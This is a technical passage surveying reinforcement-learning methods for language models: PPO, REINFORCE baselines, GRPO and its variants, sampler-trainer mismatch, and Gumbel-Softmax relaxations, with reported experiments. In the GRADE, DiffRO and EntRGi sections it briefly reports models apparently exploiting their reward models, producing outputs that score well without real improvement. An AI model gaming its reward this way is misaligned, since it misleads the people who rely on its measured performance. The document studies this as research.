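Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho_t$ when $\rho_t$ is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer bound otherwise.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ has its usual value of 0.2 and the one-word policy writes "yes" with probability 0.2. If "yes" has a positive advantage, its gradient falls to zero once the probability passes 0.24. If an update accidentally lowers the probability to 0.1, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the probability further in the desired direction once it passes the limit, though other samples can still carry it past.

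At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so PPO never clips if it takes only one step per batch. Lambert says one to four steps per batch are common. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, used four PPO iterations per batch for their 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable.

The program trains the value network alongside the policy, to reduce the squared difference between the network's predictions and the rewards that followed. It then discards the batch and samples a new one.

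### Four models in memory

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics* that PPO must load up to four models at once: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference. The value network takes far more memory than the reward model or the reference, which are frozen, because it is also being trained and needs room for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for a frozen model.

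The table applies those figures to models of 7 billion parameters each. It leaves out the working memory for generating text and for backpropagation.

| Models loaded | Memory |
|---|---|
| Policy, value network, reward model, reference | 252 GB |
| Policy, reward model, reference | 140 GB |
| Policy, reference | 126 GB |
| Policy alone | 112 GB |

Removing the value network saves 44% of the total. Replacing the reward model with a simple automatic check and dropping the KL penalty save much less.

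### How PPO became the standard

Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons for their style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation, with a person picking the best of four texts in each. They trained the policy for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response. Because a reward model scored the responses, the policy could train on about 400 of them for every human comparison on the style tasks, and about 33 on summarisation.

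In their methods section, they name PPO without saying why they chose it. They used an existing implementation, PPO2, and kept the default values for most settings. They plausibly chose PPO because an in-house algorithm with working code was convenient, but they don't say so.

OpenAI stayed with PPO in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Two years later, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses written by people, trained a reward model on human rankings of its outputs, and then optimised the policy with PPO. They also mixed in pretraining updates to limit drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. The reason they recorded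 for using PPO was that the summarisation work had used it.

Precedent also explains much of PPO's wider adoption. Lambert writes that it was common knowledge that ChatGPT used a variant of PPO, and that many early projects built on that. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute PPO's popularity to its use in the early RLHF papers. Neither explanation includes a comparison in which PPO outperformed simpler estimators on language models.

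### Returning to REINFORCE

Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, compared PPO with simpler policy-gradient methods in 2024. They argued that PPO solves problems that arise when a policy starts from random weights, and that a pretrained language model hardly has those problems.

They fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues alone. Within each setting, every method that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the reference summaries or, for the dialogues, with the responses that human labellers had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

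| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

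RAFT trains on the best-scoring of several responses, and DPO trains on recorded preference pairs. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without ratios or clipping, so it still uses a value network as its baseline.

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested PPO's components on the Llama dialogue task. The reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so the added bias hurt more than the reduced noise helped. Across all their settings, clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

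Their explanation is that pretraining and the prompt leave the policy few likely choices, which makes large, erratic gradient updates much less likely. They found that, after the first token of a response, the Llama model before reinforcement learning put about 60% of the probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on text, including the one by Ranzato and colleagues, came from models with random or weak starting points.

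The clipping result applies to training with few gradient steps per batch. Ahmadian and colleagues took two, so the policy had little opportunity to move away from the one that generated the responses. Some later methods take many more steps, so clipping has a larger effect.

A more serious objection is that their PPO baseline may have been weak. On the Llama dialogue task, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. Responses that short suggest that something went wrong in training, and they would be at a disadvantage when GPT-4 picked the more helpful response. They also tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO, which probably didn't matter because every method ended up with the same rate, $10^{-6}$. But that was the lowest rate they tried, so PPO might have done better with a lower one.

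With Llama, vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 20 points. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping made little difference, so most of the gap must come from how PPO used the value network's predictions. This fits their claim that relying on such predictions does harm, but a badly trained value network would have the same effect, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

The margin by which PPO lost on dialogue is therefore weak evidence. Comparing vanilla policy gradient with REINFORCE is more informative because it doesn't depend on the PPO run. On summaries, vanilla policy gradient had a win rate of 70.4% using a value network the size of the policy as its baseline, while REINFORCE had 70.7% using a running average of past rewards. The value network took substantial memory and compute but brought no visible benefit. However, GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, and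 Ahmadian and colleagues did not check its judgments against those of humans.

### GRPO and DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already dropped the value network in early 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning called *DeepSeekMath*. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. With $G$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

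$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the response gets the same advantage. The KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss, where PPO subtracts it from the reward.

Lambert gives two reasons for removing the value network. It uses memory, and researchers have no established practice for training a value function on top of a language model. *SALT* (2026) adds that rewards usually arrive only at the end of a response, which makes values for individual tokens harder to learn.

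GRPO is close to leave-one-out REINFORCE. If the one-word policy writes "yes" once and "no" three times, GRPO gives "yes" an advantage of 1.73 and each "no" −0.58. The leave-one-out values were 1 and −1/3, in the same proportion. The difference lies in dividing by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a large group, the division multiplies a prompt's expected gradient by about

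$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the policy's success rate on that prompt. The factor is 2 when half the responses succeed and 10 when one in a hundred does. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a factor can change the direction of the combined gradient over many prompts as well as its length. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which makes its advantages equal to the leave-one-out ones up to a constant. Lambert notes a cost to this, because prompts on which only a few responses succeed may be the ones with the most to teach.

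GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the project's development. DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning had depended on supervised examples that were slow to gather. For R1-Zero, the team applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without supervised examples, and used simple rules to reward correct answers and the required format. For R1 itself, the team kept the reinforcement learning and added a small amount of human-designed data to fix the form of the output.

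Rules scored R1-Zero's outputs, so this step needed no learned reward model. GRPO's group baseline replaced the value network. The scoring rules, like unit tests, have no gradient, so the team would have needed a method that works from scores alone even if text had been differentiable.

### Keeping long runs stable

Reasoning models write long responses and train for many steps, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that instabilities in GRPO build up over such runs. One is entropy collapse, in which the policy's probabilities become so concentrated that its responses to a prompt are nearly identical. The rewards within a group then tend to be identical too, which leaves every advantage at zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls groups with identical rewards GRPO's one blind spot.

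ByteDance's DAPO (2025) makes four changes to GRPO. *APPO* (2026) describes them as a response to entropy collapse and unstable training on long reasoning. One change, "clip-higher", raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The ordinary upper limit mostly restricts unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. If a rare token reached the upper limit in each of ten batches, it could become 6 times as likely under the old limit and almost 12 times as likely under the new one.

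DAPO also filters out groups in which every response has the same score, a step called dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* finds that this raises accuracy but makes training less efficient, because the program still has to generate the responses it throws away.

GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. It therefore penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. DAPO gives every token in the batch equal weight and penalises responses that run too long. It also omits the KL penalty, which leaves clipping as the only restraint on the policy (*UP*, 2026).

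Alibaba's Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO, 2025) addresses erratic probability ratios. The reward applies to a whole response, but PPO and GRPO compute a ratio for each token. In a long response, one extreme ratio can dominate the update, or clipping can remove scattered tokens and break up the signal. Lambert describes the problem as worst in large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. GSPO uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

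$$\rho_i = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The exponent is essential because without it, 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.01 would give a sequence ratio of about 21,000 instead of 1.01. Averaging keeps the ratio so close to 1 that GSPO needs much narrower limits, and Lambert lists defaults of 0.9997 and 1.0004.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, objected to PPO's clipping because a clipped token gets no gradient, even though it may be a rare but important step in a chain of reasoning. MiniMax's method, CISPO (2025), limits the ratio but uses it only as a constant weight on the ordinary REINFORCE term, so every token still contributes to the gradient.

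### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Much of the work in 2026 concerns a mismatch between two pieces of software. Developers generate responses with an inference engine built for speed and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights but give slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the text is sampled from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

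The sampling and training engines can disagree partly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example from a 4-bit number format in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different subnetwork, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains. When sampling and training run at the same time, the sampler also often has weights that are a few updates old.

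The one-word policy shows why small differences can do lasting damage. Suppose that every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training engine gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, but the sampler gives it 0.18. The average update should be zero, but it is

$$0.18 \times 0.8 + 0.82 \times (-0.2) = -0.02$$

Training therefore makes "yes" less likely. The program then copies the new weights to the sampler, which again gives "yes" slightly too low a probability, so the error repeats. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. Subtracting a group's average reward reduces drift but does not remove it, because some unfinished responses are more promising than others, so their expected advantage is not zero.

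Importance sampling can correct the mismatch exactly, but it adds a lot of noise. In one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that exact correction made their bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times as large as the bound without correction, because of a few tokens to which the engines assigned very different probabilities. Developers therefore use partial corrections. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, often at 2, and IcePop drops tokens whose weight falls outside a set range. Yu and colleagues propose a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token. This cap gave the highest average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they trained.

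Others try to make the engines agree by running both in a more precise 16-bit format or forcing both to choose the same subnetworks. Marek and Ryabinin report that removing the mismatch completely would make sampling much less efficient.

Their own remedy, score centering, subtracts the average update that the sampler's probabilities would produce regardless of reward, which is the −0.02 in the example. The program can calculate this from the sampler's 128 most likely tokens at each position. On models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, score centering matched or outperformed methods based on importance sampling when the sampler used low-precision numbers. In a small independent test in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026), entropy collapsed in a GRPO run with 4-bit sampling but not in a repeat with score centering. Lambert writes that many leading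 laboratories have quietly reported using the method.

### What developers use now

Developers who publish their methods now commonly train the largest models without a value network. DeepSeek trains separate expert models for different domains with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then distills them into DeepSeek-V4, whose largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes an agent model trained with GRPO, a filter on the training groups and a correction for sampler mismatch. A 2026 survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, still calls PPO the long-standing standard and GRPO the efficient alternative for agents.

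*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba used an adapted form of GSPO to train Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, to build whole software repositories. This version limits the ratio for each whole attempt to between 0.995 and 1.005 and also applies token-level weights, capped at 5. Each update used 32 tasks with 16 attempts per task, so 48 updates required about 24,600 attempts. Training took 75 hours and raised the success rate on a repository-building benchmark from 52.5% to 58.5%.

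At this scale, waiting for samples takes a lot of time. The program cannot calculate a group's advantages until all 16 attempts have finished, and for 61% of the tasks with complete timing records, the slowest attempt took at least four hours. Wang and colleagues therefore built a system that moves processors between sampling and training as attempts finish. Compared with a fixed division of the same hardware, it reduced the total time from 135 hours to 75.

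## Gumbel-Softmax and other approximate gradients through text

Policy-gradient methods use a reward model's score but not its gradient, because the gradient cannot pass back through the sampled tokens. Relaxation methods make this possible by replacing each sampled token with a smooth approximation during training. The resulting gradient is biased because it is the gradient of a slightly different objective.

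The main relaxation, Gumbel-Softmax, dates from 2016, three years before Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO.

### The Gumbel-max trick

A program can sample a token exactly by adding random noise to every logit and taking the token with the largest total:

$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad \text{token} = \arg\max_i\, (z_i + g_i)$$

Here each $u_i$ is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and $g_i$ follows a Gumbel distribution. The trick works because $-\log u_i$ behaves like a random waiting time. The index $i$ with the largest $z_i + g_i$ is also the one with the smallest $e^{-z_i} \cdot (-\log u_i)$, and this second quantity is the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $e^{z_i}$. The chance that event $i$ comes first is its share of the total rate, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability.

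The one-word policy has logits of −1.386 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the noise is 1.0 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the totals are −0.386 and 0.2, so the policy writes "no". Over many draws, the policy writes "yes" 20% of the time.

The noise doesn't depend on the parameters, so all the randomness is now outside the part of the computation that training has to differentiate. The remaining obstacle is the arg max. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) points out that the derivative of the arg max is 0 except where the winner changes, where it is undefined. But the arg max is a single deterministic operation, and it is easy to smooth.

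### Smoothing the choice

Maddison and colleagues replaced the arg max with a softmax, as did Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, who found the same method independently:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

The result is a soft token, a list of weights over the vocabulary that add up to one. A language model normally looks up the embedding of the token it has just generated. With a soft token, the program takes the weighted average of all the embeddings and passes that to the next generation step. It does the same at the reward model's input. Every operation is then differentiable, so backpropagation can run from the score to the policy's parameters.

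The temperature $\tau$ controls how close a soft token is to a real one. With the noise above, "yes" gets a weight of 0.36 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.003 at $\tau = 0.1$. The derivative of this weight with respect to the logit of "yes" is

$$\frac{dw}{d\theta} = \frac{w(1-w)}{\tau}$$

which is 0.23 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.028 at $\tau = 0.1$. If the noise had produced a tie between the words, $w$ would be 0.5 and the derivative $0.25/\tau$, or 2.5 at the lower temperature. At low temperatures, then, most draws have almost no gradient, and the few near-ties have a very large one. At $\tau = 0.01$, only about 1.5% of draws give "yes" a weight between 0.01 and 0.99.

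### Bias against variance

Suppose the reward for a soft token is simply its weight on "yes". As a function of the noise, $w(1-w)/\tau$ is a bump centred on the tie, with an area of exactly 1 and a width proportional to $\tau$. Averaging over the noise means averaging the noise's probability density under this bump. As $\tau$ shrinks, the bump narrows to a spike and the average approaches the density at the tie, which is $p(1-p) = 0.16$, the exact gradient. The area under the squared bump is $1/(6\tau)$, so at low temperatures

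$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{6\tau} - \big(p(1-p)\big)^2$$

and the variance grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. At high temperatures the bump is wide and low, which reduces the noise but makes the average gradient too small.

| Estimator | Mean gradient (exact value 0.16) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-Softmax, $\tau = 10$ | 0.025 | 0.0005 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, $\tau = 2$ | 0.099 | 0.026 |
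| Gumbel-Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | 0.138 | 0.08 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.160 | 0.49 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.160 | 1.63 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.16 | 0.32 |

At $\tau = 1$, the relaxation's gradient estimate has a quarter of the noise of REINFORCE, but its average is 14% too small. With one parameter, this bias only slows learning. In a real network, the shortfall differs from token to token, so the combined gradient can also point in the wrong direction. At $\tau = 0.1$, the bias is negligible, but the estimate is noisier than plain REINFORCE. Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature and gradually lowering it to a small value above zero.

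A second bias comes from the reward. The true gradient depends only on the rewards for real tokens, here "yes" and "no", but the relaxed gradient also depends on the rewards for mixtures of them. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, observe that two reward functions can agree on all real inputs and still have different gradients between those inputs. A reward model is trained on real text, so its training doesn't determine how it should score a blend of 36% "yes" and 64% "no".

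### The straight-through variant

One can avoid showing blends to the reward model by using the real token in the forward pass and the soft token only for the gradient. In code, this takes one line:

$$y = y_{\text{hard}} + w - \mathrm{sg}(w)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient, which makes the program treat a quantity as a constant. The two copies of $w$ cancel when the program computes the value, leaving the real token. When it computes the gradient, only the first $w$ contributes.

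This straight-through estimator is older than Gumbel-Softmax. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) traces it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed backpropagating through a hard threshold as if it were the identity function. The paper calls the estimator clearly biased and says that the gradient it gives has the right sign for a single layer, but not necessarily through several. In *MuProp* (2015), an unbiased estimator significantly outperformed it on some tasks. Jang and colleagues then combined it with Gumbel noise.

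An earlier example shows how the straight-through gradient can fail. The reward $3y^2 - 2y^3$ is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", but its slope is zero at both. The straight-through gradient is therefore zero on every draw, while the true gradient is 0.16. The reward $-y + 6y^2 - 4y^3$ has the same values for the two words, but its slope is −1 at both, so every update makes "yes" less likely. The fully soft version comes closer to the true gradient on the first reward, averaging 0.153 at $\tau = 1$, because it also samples the slope between the two words. This works only if the reward model's scores for blends make sense.

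In the original experiments, both versions worked well on small problems. Jang and colleagues trained networks to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit, using layers of 20 discrete variables with ten possible values each. The test loss was 73.1 with REINFORCE, 59.0 with Gumbel-Softmax and 59.7 with the straight-through version. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with VIMCO, a stronger score-function method than REINFORCE, and found that each did better in some experiments. By contrast, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of times in a row, and each choice affects the next.

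### Text GANs

Researchers first tried these methods on text generation at scale with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. An image generator can learn by backpropagating through the discriminator, which acts as a reward model that keeps changing. With text, the gradient can't pass through the sampled words to the generator.

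Some teams used a relaxation. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato applied Gumbel-Softmax to text GANs in 2016, and Press and colleagues built a generator in 2017 that fed its whole output distribution into its next step. Others used policy gradients. SeqGAN (2017), the most influential of these systems, used the discriminator's score for a finished sentence as the reward for REINFORCE. It scored an unfinished sentence by completing it several times and averaging the discriminator's scores. A common motive was to reduce exposure bias, which Ranzato and colleagues had tried to solve with MIXER.

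*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) argued that the reported progress was largely an artefact of measurement. SeqGAN and its successors competed on a synthetic task in which a fixed network, the oracle, rated how likely each generated sentence was. A model could score well by repeating one likely sentence. Lowering any language model's sampling temperature, which means dividing the logits by a constant below 1 before drawing a word, has a similar effect. (This temperature applies when generating text and is separate from $\tau$.) An ordinary model trained on next-word prediction scored 9.40 on the oracle test, where lower is better, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN and 7.04 for LeakGAN. At a sampling temperature of 0.4, the same model scored 5.50.

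Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models over a range of temperatures, measuring both the quality and the diversity of the sentences. They built their own GAN, which could combine improvements from several earlier papers, and tried 300 configurations of it. They gave the ordinary model a sixth as many trials, but it still produced better quality at every level of diversity, on both the synthetic task and news text. The ordinary model also beat FM-GAN, a fully differentiable system, on news. Cooperative training, another method without reinforcement learning, tied with the ordinary model on the synthetic task but lost to it on real text. The best policy-gradient GANs had the lowest learning rate and a lot of ordinary pretraining, so much of their quality probably came from the pretraining.

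Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, measured how well GANs predicted the next character of Wikipedia text. Adversarial training worsened SeqGAN's score from 1.85 bits per character, after ordinary pretraining, to 1.99. The relaxed generator of Press and colleagues scored 3.31, compared with 1.19 for the best language model and 4.75 for random guessing. However, it had no pretraining, so these results do not show whether relaxations or policy gradients work better. The test also supplied the correct preceding text, so it did not measure the effect of exposure bias. The results of Caccia and colleagues are better evidence on exposure bias because they come from text the models generated themselves.

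Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias mattered less than the difficulty of combining adversarial training with a non-differentiable objective. GANs were also harder to tune and took more compute, so researchers had little reason to keep using them for text. But the experiments do not show how much of the difficulty came from non-differentiable sampling, because the differentiable GANs also lost to maximum-likelihood models, and every text GAN had to learn from a discriminator that changed during training. In RLHF, the policy usually learns from a fixed reward model and starts from a much stronger language model, so a relaxation might work better there.

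### GRADE

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) tested that possibility directly, using Gumbel-Softmax in place of PPO to train a language model against a learned reward. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned through small added matrices called LoRA adapters. Given the first sentence or two of a film review, the policy had to write a positive continuation of up to 64 tokens. Nel built the reward model by freezing another copy of the same architecture and training a small sentiment classifier on top with 5,000 labelled reviews.

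Four methods each ran for 250 steps with 16 responses per step, so each policy learned from about 4,000 responses. All four used the same learning rate and a KL weight of 0.1. Nel then measured the reward on prompts from 25,000 held-out reviews.

| Method | Test reward | Standard deviation of gradient | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
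| GRADE, soft tokens | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | 1.5 hours |

The straight-through version earned a reward 50% higher than PPO's and 24% higher than REINFORCE's. The soft version had exploding gradients, with norms sometimes above 200. Its reward stayed near 0.35 during training but was 0.590 on the test, where the policy wrote real tokens. This gap may have arisen because the classifier scored blended embeddings unreliably.

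Nel attributes the success of the straight-through version to low gradient variance. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a gradient estimate with a low standard deviation can still have a large bias. In the one-word example, a temperature of 2 gives a standard deviation one-twelfth of REINFORCE's, and the average gradient is still 38% too small. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when it was still about 1.82, so the experiment provides no evidence about the low temperatures at which the relaxation is nearly faithful. Nel did not measure bias, but the higher reward shows that the gradient was useful on this task.

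GRADE's straight-through version also moved much further from the reference model, reaching a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 while REINFORCE stayed near zero. At a KL weight of 0.1, a divergence of 10 gives a penalty of 1.0, which is more than the whole reward of 0.763. If the plotted divergence is the one in the training loss, REINFORCE did better on the objective that both methods were meant to maximise. Nel interprets the larger divergence as a sign that stable gradients allow more substantial updates. It might also mean that the policy found text that scores highly with the classifier but is very improbable under the reference model. The same classifier scored the text in training and testing, so reward hacking could have raised both scores. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, with human readers or another classifier as judges, would help settle the question.

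The baselines leave some doubt too. REINFORCE's reward had barely changed after 250 steps, but it could have run for about 500 in the two hours GRADE took. Nel did not test leave-one-out REINFORCE or GRPO, the two methods with group baselines. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't measure variation between runs. GRADE is best seen as evidence that a relaxation can train a modern language model on a short task with a smooth reward, but whether GRADE beats a well-tuned policy gradient is still open.

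### What the method requires

To turn a soft token into an input for the reward model, the program needs the reward model's embedding for each token in the policy's vocabulary, so the two models should share a vocabulary. GRADE's models did by design, but a reward model from another family usually has a different vocabulary from the policy's. Policy gradients avoid this problem because the program can convert the finished response to plain text and split it into tokens again with the reward model's tokenizer.

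The reward must also be differentiable, which rules out human ratings, unit tests and any model available only through an interface that returns text or a score. Straight-through tokens do not remove this requirement, because the backward pass still needs the reward's gradient. Nel writes that they produce discrete text "that can be evaluated by any reward function", but this is true only of the forward pass, and Nel's list of limitations excludes arbitrary external rewards.

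A relaxation also makes training less efficient. REINFORCE and PPO compute the gradient after the response is finished, so the training program can process all its tokens in parallel. With a relaxation, the gradient also runs through each soft token into the step that produced it. Backpropagation must therefore go back through the steps one at a time, and the program must either store every step's intermediate results or recompute them. A fast inference engine that returns only text does not return these intermediate results.

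The soft tokens also take up memory. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a response of 1,000 tokens, one copy of their weights has 100 million entries, or 200 MB in 16-bit numbers. Nel kept only the 256 largest logits at each step and recomputed intermediate results during the backward pass. Dropping the other logits saves a lot of memory, but their tokens get no direct gradient, so training cannot directly raise the probability of a good token whose probability is currently low.

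These requirements would make a relaxation a poor fit for DeepSeek-R1, which had long responses and rule-based rewards. But they do not explain why Ziegler and colleagues chose PPO in 2019. Their reward model was differentiable and shared the policy's vocabulary, and their style tasks required only 24 tokens, fewer than GRADE's 64. They could have tried Gumbel-Softmax, but it is unclear from their paper whether they considered it.

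### Speech tokens

Relaxations are more practical in speech synthesis. In many current systems, a language model reads a text and writes a sequence of discrete speech tokens, which other networks convert into sound. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) describes DiffRO, a method developed at Alibaba. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to synthesise audio for every sample before scoring it. DiffRO instead trains a speech recogniser that reads the tokens directly. The reward is the log-probability that the recogniser gives to the original text, and Gumbel-Softmax allows the reward's gradient to reach the language model.

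This application meets the main requirements. Gao and colleagues built the recogniser to accept the policy's own tokens, and its output is differentiable. Their objective was correct pronunciation, which a neural network can judge well.

On a standard benchmark, DiffRO cut the word error rate of CosyVoice 2.0 from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. Starting from a version fine-tuned on a few speakers, it also beat direct preference optimization (DPO), with error rates of 1.09% against 1.27% in Chinese and 2.57% against 3.28% in English. The comparison with DPO is not quite even, because Gao and colleagues chose the preference pairs for both accuracy and similarity to the speaker's voice, while this version of DiffRO optimised only recognition.

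Another of their experiments shows the danger of scoring an intermediate product, since a gradient can only improve what the reward model measures. They trained the model to produce speech of a chosen quality on a five-point scale, with the reward model predicting that quality from the tokens. With a target of 2, the predicted quality fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the quality of the actual audio hardly changed, going from 3.84 to 3.77. The networks that turn tokens into sound were trained on clean recordings and removed most of the noise that the language model had learned to produce.

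### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models also suit reward gradients better than ordinary language models do. They predict every masked position at once, so a gradient can adjust all those predictions without passing through a long chain of earlier tokens.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* introduces EntRGi, which mixes soft and straight-through tokens at each position. The sampled token's share is the entropy of the model's prediction divided by its maximum possible value, so it is near 0 when the model is confident and near 1 when the model is very uncertain. The reward model can handle the average embedding when one token has nearly all the probability, because the average is then close to a real token's embedding. But when the probability is spread over many tokens, the average resembles none of them, so EntRGi relies on the sampled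 token.

In the main experiment, gradients adjusted the predictions of Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, as it generated text. Each method produced four responses per prompt, and only the highest reward counted. On the Reward-Bench-2 prompts, the reward was 2.99 without gradients, 3.62 with straight-through tokens, 3.95 with soft tokens and 3.91 with EntRGi. EntRGi scored highest on the other two sets of prompts. Scores from a separate judge model, on a scale of 1 to 5, differed much less: 4.15 without gradients, 4.22 with either straight-through or soft tokens, and 4.25 with EntRGi. Taking more than four gradient steps per round lowered the judge's scores, which suggests that the method had begun to exploit the reward model.

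The experiments also tested how closely the vocabularies of the diffusion model and the reward model must match. About half the tokens of another diffusion model, LLaDA, had no counterpart in the reward model. The program set their embeddings to zero, so they received no gradient. EntRGi still beat sampling without gradients, which suggests that a partial match can be enough, though the later gains in training were smaller than with Dream.

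The same method can supply training data. The model generates responses under reward guidance and is then fine-tuned on them, so the reward gradient shapes the text but never reaches the model's parameters. After equal numbers of training steps, guided training achieved up to 70% more reward than a version of GRPO for diffusion models, in line with earlier findings on image generators. But backpropagating through the reward model made each step slower, and guided training was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings.

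### Following the gradient while decoding

Reward gradients can also steer an ordinary language model without any training. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM; Dathathri et al., 2019) is an early example. Nel describes it as using gradients through soft token representations to control text as the model generates it.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, apply the idea to mathematical reasoning. The model first writes a complete solution, and the program keeps the logits for every token. It then improves those logits by gradient descent, using straight-through tokens and a loss that combines two terms:

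$$L(y) = -\lambda\, r(x, y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The first favours a high reward, and the second keeps the text probable under the original model to limit reward hacking. The program draws a new first token from the improved logits. If it differs from the old one, the model writes a new solution from that point, and the program keeps the new token only if the new solution has a higher reward. It then moves to the second token. To save time, it skips tokens the model is already confident about and those with small gradients.

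With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 71.2% for a single greedy answer to 80.4%. Sampling eight solutions and keeping the one with the highest reward gave 77.8%. The gain over best-of-eight was smaller on AMC competition problems (56.8% against 55.9%). On the 2025 AIME competition, a majority vote over eight answers was more accurate (22.5% against 20.0%).

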